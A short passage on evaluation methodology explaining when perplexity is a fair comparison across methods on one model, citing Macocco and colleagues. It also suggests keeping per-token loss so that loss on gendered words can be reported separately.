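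Within one paper, perplexity is a fair way to compare several methods on the same model, because the text, tokenizer and script are the same for all of them. Macocco and colleagues, who criticize perplexity, also think it may be suitable for comparing models, though not for judging individual texts.

If researchers saved the loss on each token instead of only the average, they could report the loss on gendered words separately from the rest of the text without running the model again.
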